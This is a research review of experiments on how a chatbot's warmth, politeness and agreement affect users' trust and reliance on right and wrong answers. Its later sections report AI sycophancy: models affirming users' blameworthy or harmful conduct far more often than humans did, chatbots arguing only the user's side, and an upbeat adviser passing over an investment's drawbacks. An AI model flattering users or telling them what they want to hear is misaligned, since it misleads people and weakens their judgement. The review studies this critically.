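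The trust and diagnosis scores don't show how often people accepted wrong advice. With only sixteen people, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference between the two conditions, so it can't establish that they were equal. It gives good reason to think that a machine's manner can affect how well people work with it, but much weaker support for the claim that a pleasant manner makes people trust bad advice.

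### Experiments in which rudeness helped

Parasuraman also worked on a follow-up that varied the tone of voice, which is closer to warmth than the timing of interruptions is. In *Could you be a little nicer?*, De Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009) had fourteen people monitor unmanned vehicles in a firefighting simulation and send them to rescue sites. An assistant with a friendly or rude voice recommended where to send the vehicles, and it was right 80% or 60% of the time. People were more accurate when the voice was rude.

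The researchers also asked people questions during the task to measure how well they knew what was going on. People knew least when the assistant was friendly and only 60% reliable, which is when they most needed to pay attention. This fits the worry that a friendly manner makes people less watchful. But the results were preliminary, and the questions measured people's awareness of the situation, not whether they accepted wrong advice.

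In a later and much larger experiment at Clemson University, Guyton (2021) analysed data from 204 students who worked online with an aid that had no name, face or voice (*The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*). Some played a taxi dispatcher and had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map. Others did the same task as a military commander, matching friendly units to enemy ones. Each student completed four blocks of 50 trials.

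In two blocks, the aid listed all possible pairs and their distances in random order. In the other two, it sorted them from best to worst, so the student only had to choose the top pair when the aid was right. For each kind of list, the aid was 80% reliable in one block and 60% in the other.

Guyton varied etiquette through the messages shown after each choice. The polite version praised students for correct choices ("great job") and apologised when they were wrong. The rude version confirmed correct choices without praise and responded to wrong ones with a red message and an exclamation mark, such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare". The table gives the main averages.

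| Measure | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Correct choices, military task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Correct choices, sorted list | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Stated reliance on the aid, sorted list (10 to 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Confidence in managing without the aid (10 to 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Total trust score, taxi task (40 to 400) | 225 | 224 |
| Total trust score, military task (40 to 400) | 222 | 222 |

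Rudeness improved accuracy in the taxi task and with the sorted list, though etiquette accounted for only about 1 to 2% of the variation in scores. Rudeness had no clear effect on accuracy in the military task or with the unsorted list.

Guyton reports in the abstract that users trusted the polite automation more "in some trust categories", but the total trust scores were almost identical. The polite version scored higher on one of the four questions, which asked how confident students were that they could succeed *without* the aid. Lee and See treat this self-confidence as separate from trust, and it is usually a reason to rely on a machine less. Rudeness lowered scores on this question but, with the sorted list, raised scores on the question about reliance. Both questions count towards the total, so these changes may have partly cancelled out.

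*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance* (2023), a published article on the research, concludes that bad etiquette increased reliance and *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine instead of one's own judgement. This improved performance when the aid was most capable, with a sorted list and 80% reliability. It also increased the students' workload and made them less confident in themselves.

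More reliance on the aid could have helped. A student who always chose the top pair on the sorted list would have been right 80% of the time with the better aid and 60% with the worse one, or 70% overall. The students averaged 72.4% across those blocks, so studying the map gained them very little. Anyone who scored below 80% with the better aid could have improved by always following it, but always following the worse aid would have hurt anyone who scored above 60% with it.

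The improvement is therefore poor evidence that rudeness helped students tell good advice from bad. The aid was usually right, so students may have improved by accepting more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Guyton's thesis reports overall accuracy but not separate rates for accepting right and wrong advice, so its figures cannot show which explanation is correct.

The thesis gives some information about calibration. Lee and See use the word *resolution* for how finely people's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Resolution is poor if trust hardly changes when a machine becomes much better or worse. Raising the aid's reliability from 60% to 80% increased students' total trust score only from 214 to 232, or 4.5 points per question. Sorting the list, which made the advice easier to use, increased it more, from 209 to 238. Etiquette made no difference to the total.

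One explanation from the Clemson work, as Pak and colleagues summarise it, is that people rely more on an impolite machine because it makes them doubt that they can manage alone or makes the task feel harder. Guyton also suggests that the curt messages and red warnings were easier to take in, that they kept students alert, or that students wanted to beat the rude machine. Students may have had particular trouble staying alert. They also had to respond whenever a certain name appeared on the screen, and 156 of the 204 caught fewer than a tenth of those cues.

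If the doubt explanation is right and criticism makes people rely on a machine by lowering their confidence in themselves, encouragement might raise that confidence and make them rely on it less. Warmth could then increase trust in the assistant while reducing the user's need for it. Which effect was stronger would depend on whether the machine praised the user or merely sounded pleasant.

The 2004 and 2021 experiments may have produced opposite results because they studied different behaviour under the same name. Parasuraman and Miller's bad-mannered aid interrupted people while they worked. Guyton's aid commented on their choices afterwards, too late to disturb those choices. Pak and colleagues also point to the kind of help the aids gave. The 2004 aid mainly helped people interpret information, whereas Guyton found that etiquette affected accuracy only when the aid recommended a choice.

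### Machines with names, voices and human features

Politeness is only one way to make a machine seem human. In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car that also had a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the named car more than the other self-driving car, although it could do no more. The researchers used questionnaires and also measured people's physical reactions and behaviour, such as how startled they were in a simulated accident.

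This is good evidence that human features can raise trust when the machine's ability stays the same. It does not show that the extra trust was misplaced. The experiment also cannot measure rates of overreliance and underreliance, because a calm passenger has not decided to accept or reject anything.

*Almost human* (2016), led by Ewart de Visser, who also led the firefighting study, is more informative because the advice people received gradually became less reliable. The advice came from a computer, a human-like avatar or a person. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people were less certain how good the advice was. When the advisers also tried to repair trust after errors, as people do, the differences between them largely disappeared.

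This result means that human-like features can worsen calibration by making trust fall too slowly when advice gets worse. Whether anyone ended up trusting an adviser too much also depends on their initial trust in it.

Studies of AI "teammates" resemble current uses of AI more closely, but they mostly provide evidence about attitudes. *Understanding the Impact and Design of AI Teammate Etiquette* compared teammates that followed traditional etiquette for machines with teammates that ignored it. People trusted the well-mannered ones more and thought that both the AI and the team performed better. These judgements don't show whether people's trust matched the AI's ability. People also disagreed about which behaviours they liked, so the same manner may raise one user's trust and annoy another.

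People's attitudes to automated aids can be a poor guide to how they use them. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject help from the automated aids. A human-like design might reduce that rejection, which would be useful if the aid was good.

### What carries over to language models

The finding most likely to carry over to AI assistants is that a machine's manner can change how people use it even when its reliability stays the same. The change need not come from trust: in the Clemson work, rudeness affected workload and self-confidence, and in the firefighting simulation, the friendly, unreliable assistant left people less aware of their surroundings. A chatbot experiment that measures only trust could therefore miss part of the effect of tone.

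The direction of the effect carries over less well to AI assistants. Most of these experiments compared good manners with bad ones, whereas developers of AI assistants are choosing between a warm assistant and a more neutral one. Comparing a polite aid with one that interrupts or scolds does not show whether extra friendliness helps or harms.

Pak and colleagues argue that this gap may be smaller than it looks. They start from *face*, which Miller defines as the positive social value that a person claims for themselves. Asking, correcting and instructing can all threaten face, and politeness softens the threat. A neutral answer doesn't soften it, so users may find the answer slightly rude even if nobody intended that. Guyton's example is the terse voice that announces a bagging error at a supermarket self-checkout. If people react to neutral chatbots the same way, the etiquette experiments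 are more relevant to chatbots, but this needs testing.

Researchers could also fix and measure the reliability of the earlier machines. Guyton's aid was right 60% or 80% of the time throughout a block, and students learned after every choice whether they had been correct. A chatbot may answer one question very well and get the next one wrong, and users often never find out which answers were wrong. Because users have less evidence of a chatbot's reliability, its manner may influence their trust more. The nearly equal trust scores in the Clemson experiment are therefore weak evidence that manner has little effect on trust in chatbots.

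The tasks were narrow, too. A dispatcher who doubted the aid could compare the distances on the map, but people often ask a chatbot about something because they can't judge the answer themselves. Pak and colleagues add that earlier aids supported a particular step in a task, while a chatbot automates conversation itself, including its social and emotional aspects. They think this may make users especially prone to depend too much on chatbots, but also more responsive to changes in etiquette.

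Pak and colleagues describe a *lumberjack effect*, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. As automation becomes more capable and reliable, people perform better with it and work less hard, but they also come to depend on it, so its failures do more damage. On this account, a friendly manner that makes people less watchful might do little harm most of the time but a lot when an otherwise excellent assistant makes a serious mistake.

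Finally, the manner of the earlier machines could not change their answers. Researchers could give the firefighting assistant a rude voice without altering what it recommended, and the self-driving car drove no differently when it had a name. A language model conveys its tone and its answer in the same words. The warmth-training experiments showed that training a model to sound kinder can also change how often it is right. Even a rewrite that only adds courtesy may make a claim sound more tentative or a warning easier to miss. An experiment on tone alone therefore has to hold the substance of the answers fixed, which takes more effort with a chatbot than it did with a cockpit aid.

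## Experiments that change the assistant's tone and hold its answers fixed

Researchers can hold the substance of a chatbot's answers fixed by rewriting each answer in a warmer style and showing the two versions to different people. To measure calibration, they also need to include both right and wrong answers, because a tone that makes people more accepting does harm when an answer is wrong and helps when it is right.

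Few experiments change the assistant's tone while holding its answers fixed. In the one that comes closest, people agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one when the chatbot was wrong, but they seem to have done so when it was right as well. In other experiments, a warm tone had little effect on people's decisions or made the assistant less persuasive.

### The same trivia answers in two tones

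In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions whose answers tend to differ between web sources. One question was which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but many web pages name Asian elephants, which recognised themselves in a more famous 2006 study. Participants rated their familiarity with the topics as low, at about 2 out of 7.

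Each page showed a chatbot's answer before the participant had typed anything. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, chosen at random. Participants were randomly assigned to see either a neutral or a warm chatbot for all six questions. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write a right and a wrong answer to each question in a neutral style, and then to rewrite both in a warm style. Every warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further.

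Participants could also question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. These options made the experiment more like everyday use, but they meant that the researchers fixed only the chatbot's opening answers. GPT-4.1 generated the later replies live. The researchers told it to be warm in the warm condition and gave it no style instructions in the neutral one, because its default tone was already fairly neutral. About 60% of participants never wrote to the chatbot, so most saw only its fixed answers.

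The table shows how the warm tone changed participants' choices. The coefficients come from logistic models, and a coefficient of zero means no effect. The odds ratio expresses the same result as a multiple of the odds. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if warmth had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below .05.

| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | Odds ratio | p |
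|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | 1.60 | .077 |
| Chose the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | .347 |
| Chose the correct answer, all questions | 0.18 | 1.20 | .225 |

The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, which is the effect assumed in the worked example. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result and suggest that people feel uncertain when the chatbot contradicts other sources, and that warmth then makes them more likely to side with the chatbot without their noticing its influence.

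However, warmth also nearly doubled the odds that people agreed with a right answer. Having one p-value just below .05 and the other just above it does not show that the two effects differ. The coefficients are only 0.06 apart, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.5 if the two estimates are treated as independent. The data are therefore consistent with a larger effect on wrong answers, a larger effect on right answers, or no difference. Yazan and colleagues do not report a test of whether warmth's effect depends on correctness, which they would need to establish a difference.

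At face value, the results look like a greater general willingness to accept answers, with little change in discrimination. (The coefficient for all questions is lower than both of the separate ones, which seems odd for an average. A likely reason is that a tempting wrong option makes people agree less with the chatbot when it is right and more when it is wrong. The separate models can allow for this, but the combined one cannot, and that tends to shrink its coefficients.)

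This reading also explains why accuracy did not fall. As in the worked example, the gain from accepting more right answers can outweigh the loss from accepting more wrong ones. Here the loss was small, because people who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the correct one among three other options. The estimated effect on accuracy across all questions is slightly positive, but too imprecise to establish an improvement.

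### How firm the trivia result is

The finding about wrong answers is weaker than it looks from the odds ratio alone. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from an 8% increase in the odds to almost a fourfold increase. Yazan and colleagues estimated the effect of warmth in nine models of accuracy, agreement and checking, and only this result was significant. Running more tests raises the chance that at least one p-value will fall below .05 by luck.

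The models also control for how much participants trusted chatbots and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the answers, so the tone may have influenced these ratings. If it did, the coefficients leave out any effect warmth had by making people trust the chatbot more or think a question was easier for it. The total effect could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

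Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding one. Checking was mostly habit. 82 people opened ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Because people varied so much, the estimate for visits to ordinary websites can't rule out that warmth cut the odds of checking by 90%, or that it tripled them.

People's checking was also not very effective. Opening more ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy, whereas consulting other AI systems did. Only about 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from links the chatbot supplied. Tone could therefore still matter even with web access, because people had to decide what to believe when sources disagreed.

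### Chatbots that give only false health advice

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a related feature, how conversational a chatbot is. Their online experiment had 477 participants, who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a prepared set, received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style, and rated its credibility. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

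People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines work mechanically, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. A conversational reply makes a chatbot seem less like such a machine, so people are less inclined to discount what it says. Lee and See described a similar process for older automation, in which people judge a machine by the category it seems to belong to.

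All the information was false, so any increase in trust was a mistake. The result shows that style can increase belief in false claims. But the experiment included no true advice for comparison, so it cannot show whether the conversational style made people worse at spotting falsehoods or more trusting in general.

The experiment also doesn't separate warmth from conversational style. Sundar points out that a chatbot's reply addresses the user's particular question and so seems tailored to them, but tailoring and friendliness can occur separately. Warmth and conversational style do overlap in practice, and a university news article on the study describes the chatbot as "conversational or personable".

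Liao and Sundar also tested a tool for checking the information. They randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the assistant:

- one with no way to check the information
- one with a small icon warning that it might be incorrect
- one with a button that people had to click to check it before they could continue
- one with a button that they could click if they wished.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of the people who could check the chatbot's answers did so. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, so the warning icon alone was not enough to lower it.

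Comparing people who chose to click with people who didn't would exaggerate the tool's benefit if the clickers were already more sceptical. The version with the compulsory button is more informative because everyone who used it had to check, whatever their attitude. However, more than half of the people with a voluntary button did not check the false advice, and outside an experiment few users would have reason to expect every reply to be wrong.

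People's general beliefs about chatbots may matter as well as how a chatbot talks. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who watched the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a second experiment with 604 people, those who watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

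The machine video appears to have helped people notice a visible fault, which would mean it improved discrimination. The video did not change how the model wrote. But together with the work of Liao and Sundar, it suggests how tone could do more than make people generally agreeable. If a warm style makes users forget they are dealing with a machine, they may also stop looking for the kinds of mistakes machines make.

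### When there is no right answer to accept

Yazan and colleagues, who also ran the trivia experiment, got a very different result when they tested warmth on a decision about public money. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, a fictional city that needed flood protection. A panel of experts had identified risks in a planned barrier system and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

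They then talked to an assistant that ran on GPT-5.4 and argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers had written its arguments in advance, and it used the same ones with everybody. The assistant had four versions, which differed in whether it added praise and emojis and whether it explained the arguments through analogies from the participant's own work, studies or hobbies. Half the participants got the praise and emojis, and half got the analogies. After the conversation, participants rated their confidence and decided on the budget again.

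| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who switched to rejection | Perceived warmth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal framing | 11.5 | 60% | 4.24 |
| Neutral, personal framing | 4.4 | 54% | 4.73 |
| Warm, no personal framing | 4.0 | 58% | 5.37 |
| Warm, personal framing | 8.2 | 56% | 5.46 |

The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive by about 7 points (β = −.150, p = .031, where β is the effect in standardised units). But the effect of warmth depended on personal framing (interaction β = .203, p = .017). With personal framing, adding warmth made the assistant more persuasive by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Averaged over both framings, warmth had no detectable effect.

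Warmth did not detectably change people's decisions either (β = −.042, p = .607). Among the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 57% of those who talked to a warm assistant switched to rejecting it, as did 57% of those who talked to a neutral one. With a sample this small, the true difference could still be about 11 percentage points in either direction.

The size of the persuasion effect is also uncertain. Yazan and colleagues calculated that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth with a β of at least .20 in size, but the effect they found was smaller. The interaction, at .203, was also below the .24 that the experiment could reliably detect. When an experiment has a limited chance of detecting an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

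The warm and neutral answers made the same arguments at the same length (about 98 words without personal framing), but the warm ones scored higher on a standard readability formula. Once the researchers controlled for readability, the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant. Because the instructions to be warm also made the text easier to read, the experiment cannot separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of simpler prose.

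The scenario had no correct answer, so neither the experts nor the assistant was right. A participant who changed their mind may have improved their decision or made it worse. The experiment is useful evidence against the assumption that a warmer assistant is always more influential, but it doesn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether people trusted the assistant too much.

An earlier experiment, *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), also measured reliance without letting people judge the answers. Fifty people played a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw only the start of each reply, such as "I believe it's...", and decided whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. One agent began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", and another used the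 same expressions of confidence with no greeting.

The greetings raised people's ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. Across players, changes in perceived competence predicted changes in reliance better than changes in perceived warmth did. A greeting may therefore affect reliance mainly by making an agent seem a little more capable, as the halo effect would predict. But this is a correlation, and people may have rated an agent as more competent because they had already decided to rely on it.

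The small effect on reliance is also an average over right and wrong answers, and players never saw those answers. In a real chat, users can read the answer and judge whether it makes sense, so a greeting might matter less. But a reply that is warm throughout gives users more to respond to than one friendly phrase before a hidden answer.

### An adviser whose personality changed its advice

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan and colleagues) cites an experiment with AI financial advisers as evidence that users trust a warm chatbot more even when its guidance is worse. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues reported the experiment in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025). They compared two advisers that ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and reserved. The final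 sample for this comparison was 31 people, who each used both advisers.

Each participant played an investor with particular goals. The adviser first asked about those goals, then discussed four companies, one at a time. Participants then ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in them. The average correlation between their rankings and a ranking based on a financial expert's scores was 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

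Despite this, participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, rating their intention at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.89 for the other adviser (p = .005). The researchers also measured *emotional trust* by asking whether people felt content to rely on the adviser. They found no detectable difference among all participants (5.15 against 5.04, p = .600). The difference was significant only among people whose goals both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034). Judging by the averages, this group seems to have had only 17 members.

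The evidence that the extroverted adviser's guidance was worse is also weak. A random ranking of four companies will often match an expert's fairly well or fairly badly by luck. Even averaged over about 30 people, luck can easily move each adviser's score by 0.1, so a gap of 0.14 could well be chance. Takayanagi and colleagues tested several other differences in ranking quality for significance, but not this one.

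The advisers' language may explain why the advice was worse. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer that expressed uncertainty. It tended to stress an investment's attractions and pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced account. The personality therefore changed both how friendly the adviser sounded and what participants learned about the companies.

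For this reason, the experiment only partly belongs with those that hold the answers fixed. It illustrates what can happen in a real product, where an instruction to be cheerful may also lead the assistant to leave out bad news. Users might then prefer the adviser partly because it tells them less about what could go wrong. The experiment doesn't show that people trust a warmer version of the same advice more.

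Participants also struggled to notice good advice when personality was not involved. In a separate comparison with 29 people, one adviser used what it had learned about the investor's goals and another ignored it. Participants' rankings matched the expert's more closely after they talked with the first adviser (0.31 against 0.11), but they rated their trust in the two advisers almost the same.

### Why the results differ

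The simplest explanation for small effects is that both experiments compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one. In the trivia experiment, people rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at an average of 4.78 out of 7, above the midpoint of 4, and the warm one's at 5.66. In the flood experiment, the averages were 4.49 and 5.41.

Both experiments could miss a real effect of warmth if moving from a cold assistant to a moderately friendly one changes trust a lot and further friendliness adds little. Trust could also rise with warmth up to a point and then fall, if people find a very enthusiastic assistant insincere. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to test at least three levels of warmth, including a truly cold one.

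Developers may still find the narrower comparison useful. Ordinary language models are friendly by default, so a company is more likely to be choosing between pleasant and effusive assistants than between pleasant and cold ones. For that choice, the existing experiments suggest small or inconsistent effects. They can't show how models' existing friendliness affects users' trust.

A similar problem has come up in research on confident wording. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 examples of medical advice from a chatbot, some worded confidently and others tentatively. The wording made little difference to their judgments, but people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident in both cases. Users may not perceive a difference in tone even when researchers have changed the wording.

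Both experiments by Yazan and colleagues created warmth with emojis, greetings and praise for the question, which are easy to add without changing an answer. But these features capture only a small part of warmth, and in some settings they may backfire. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the flood assistant seem less competent, and that praise may have made people suspect it of trying to persuade them. Both explanations are plausible for a serious decision about public safety, but the experiment doesn't directly support either.

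People also react differently to the same cues. After the trivia task, only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it. Three said it made the chatbot more believable, and four said it made it less so. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". An average effect near zero could therefore mean that cheerfulness raises some users' trust and lowers others'.

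Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to show a different kind of warmth, based on empathy and reassurance without emojis. An assistant that responds to a user's worry may earn more trust than one that adds emojis to factual answers. *Personalized to Persuade* recommends testing empathy and responsiveness next. Until someone does, research on how warmth training affects models and research on how users react to warmth will largely concern different kinds of warmth.

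A more responsive kind of warmth may have a stronger effect on attitudes. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, discuss an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on a medical decision-support system. One version sensed the user's emotions and adapted how it explained its predictions. People rated it as clearer, more reliable and more trustworthy than a basic version that used the same prediction model. As Sorin and Klang point out, the experiment did not test whether users made better decisions or caught errors, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved. Some of it may have been, since a clearer explanation is a real improvement.

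Uncertainty may also explain part of the difference between the trivia and flood experiments. On the trivia questions, people often faced conflicting sources on a subject they knew almost nothing about. In the flood experiment, they heard an argument they could assess themselves, and nothing happened to them if they chose badly. Tone may have more influence when people know there is a right answer but have no good way to find it. If so, warmth would matter most on the questions where users depend on the assistant.

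The medical advice experiment partly fits this idea. People trusted inaccurate advice much less than accurate advice, rating it about 2 points lower on a 7-point scale. The health problems were familiar ones such as heartburn and rashes, so many people could judge the content. But 36% thought the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate, compared with 11% for heartburn. Denecke and Gabarron didn't vary tone and accuracy independently or randomise the order of the examples, so their results can't show whether tone matters more when errors are harder to spot.

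None of these experiments involved serious consequences for the participants. The investors' money was imaginary, the flood barrier did not exist, and players' scores in the trivia game with AI agents did not affect their pay. Higher stakes could make people check more carefully and focus less on tone. They could also make people anxious, and anxious people may find a reassuring answer especially hard to doubt. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

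The chatbots were also wrong far more often than a good assistant usually is. Half of the opening answers in the trivia experiment were wrong, and all of the information in the health experiment was wrong. Some trivia participants noticed the chatbot's many mistakes, which may have made them warier of its cheerful style. Users may be less watchful with an assistant that is nearly always right, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and a friendly tone could then matter more.

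Finally, most of the samples were too small to show whether warmth increases acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, which is the most important question. Answering it takes more participants than finding out whether warmth makes people more accepting overall, because it requires comparing two uncertain effects. If warmth really had twice as large an effect on wrong answers as on right ones in the trivia experiment, a rough calculation from the experiment's standard errors suggests that researchers would need well over a thousand people to detect the difference reliably, rather than the 199 who took part. Asking each person more questions would reduce the number needed, since every participant saw only three wrong answers.

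## Flattery and agreement with the user

The tone experiments mostly left out agreement with the user, which often accompanies friendliness in practice. Warmth fine-tuning made models somewhat more likely to go along with users' mistakes, so a warm product may well be agreeable too, although tone and agreement can vary independently.

When researchers varied agreement and friendly tone separately, agreement strongly affected how people judged their own conduct, while tone had no detectable effect on those judgments. Unexpectedly, people placed more trust in agreement when it came without a friendly tone.

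### Compliments and a shifting stance

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. All four ran on GPT-4o and drew on the same background material. Sun and Wang picked the topic because opinion on it was evenly divided (45% favourable, 40% unfavourable in a pretest).

Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and then asked for the person's opinion. Next, the *adaptive* chatbots argued only for the person's side, while the *consistent* ones kept giving arguments for and against. Half of each kind were complimentary, using a warm tone and phrases like "That's an excellent point!" The other half kept to a neutral, professional style. The chats lasted about six minutes on average.

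Compliments increased *social presence*, the feeling of human contact in a conversation, from 3.56 to 4.10 on a 7-point scale. People who felt more social presence trusted the chatbot more. An adaptive stance reduced *reactance*, the annoyance and fault-finding people show when they feel pushed to change their minds. People who showed less reactance also had more trust in the chatbot, at least in its competence.

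However, combining compliments with an adaptive stance backfired. Sun and Wang asked how authentic the chatbot seemed, for example whether it was only pretending to please. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

| | Consistent stance | Adaptive stance |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting to the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it gave compliments and more authentic when its tone was neutral. Judging by the standard errors, neither effect would be statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was significant (p = .033). Sun and Wang estimate that these changes in authenticity lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised trust in the neutral one.

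People's comments help explain the pattern. Of those who talked to the complimentary, adaptive chatbot, 26 were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who talked to the neutral, adaptive chatbot noticed that it agreed with him, but thought this was because "I was making good points". Praise seems to have made people notice the sycophancy, and without it they could mistake automatic agreement for an independent judgement that they were right.

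The less visible form of sycophancy may therefore mislead people more. If a developer removed an assistant's gushing compliments but left its tendency to agree, users might trust it more without having better reason to. Sun and Wang also found that initial opinions held steady or hardened most often with the neutral, adaptive chatbot (72.9% of people, against 57.1% with the neutral, consistent one). This is weak support, because the count includes people whose opinions didn't change, and the average change was slightly larger with the consistent chatbots.

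Sun and Wang estimated how much trust changed through authenticity, not how total trust differed among the four chatbots. Agreement also raised trust by reducing reactance, so people may not have trusted the flattering, agreeable chatbot any less overall. The two tones were also hard to tell apart. People rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise, and the neutral ones 4.81. (Sun and Wang report this gap as significant, but it is too small to be significant given the printed standard errors, so one of the figures may be a misprint.) The experiment measured how much people trusted the chatbots but not how much they should have, because whether self-driving cars are a good idea is a matter of opinion.

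### Agreement about people's own conduct

People also ask chatbots whether they have treated someone badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines what it calls *social sycophancy*, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image. This can occur even when a chatbot contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it has both disagreed with them and flattered them.

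Cheng and colleagues first measured how common this is, and report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, are now old. On general requests for advice, their approval rate was 48% above that of humans. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts in which readers blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When statements described harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, the models approved 47% of the time.

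The 49% appears to be an average of these three figures, which would make it a difference in percentage points. The relative gap is larger. On the advice questions, humans approved in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, more than twice as often. These rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved. According to the article's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), such replies made up more than half of every model's replies to the advice questions.

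Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect users. The first, with 804 people, varied tone separately from agreement. Each participant imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read one reply, which told them either that they were in the wrong or that they were not, and was written either in a neutral style or like a message from a close friend. The friendly version of the criticism opened with "Hey there", explained that a friend would be honest, and ended with reassurance and a heart.

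Agreement raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.07 points on a 7-point scale and lowered their willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour by 1.34 points. Tone had no detectable effect on either outcome, and it didn't detectably change the effect of agreement. A friendly style changed the effect of agreement on people's belief that they were in the right by −0.07 points (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 0.38), so even at the edge of that range, tone would have mattered far less than agreement.

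Tone did affect how people rated the assistant. The next table, calculated from the preprint's coefficients, compares the other three replies with neutral criticism. *Moral trust* is the belief that the assistant is honest and means well, and *performance trust* is the belief that it is capable and dependable. All ratings are on scales of about seven points.

| Rating | Neutral agreement | Friendly criticism | Friendly agreement |
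|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.23 | +0.49 |

In a neutral style, agreeing with people raised moral trust by 0.61 points. In a friendly style it added nothing, because people trusted friendly criticism just as much. Neutral agreement scored highest on all four ratings, which is the pattern Sun and Wang's authenticity ratings would predict. Only the result for moral trust remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the other three rows are merely suggestive. (The *Science* article prints −0.57 for the interaction between tone and agreement on moral trust, where the preprint has −0.63. The preprint's figure fits its reported averages better.)

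In the second experiment, 801 people read the same neutral replies, but the researchers told half of them that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the same words as better. Yet agreement shifted their view of the dispute about as much whether they thought the reply came from a human or an AI. Lower trust in AI did not protect them, which is another case where people's attitudes did not match their behaviour.

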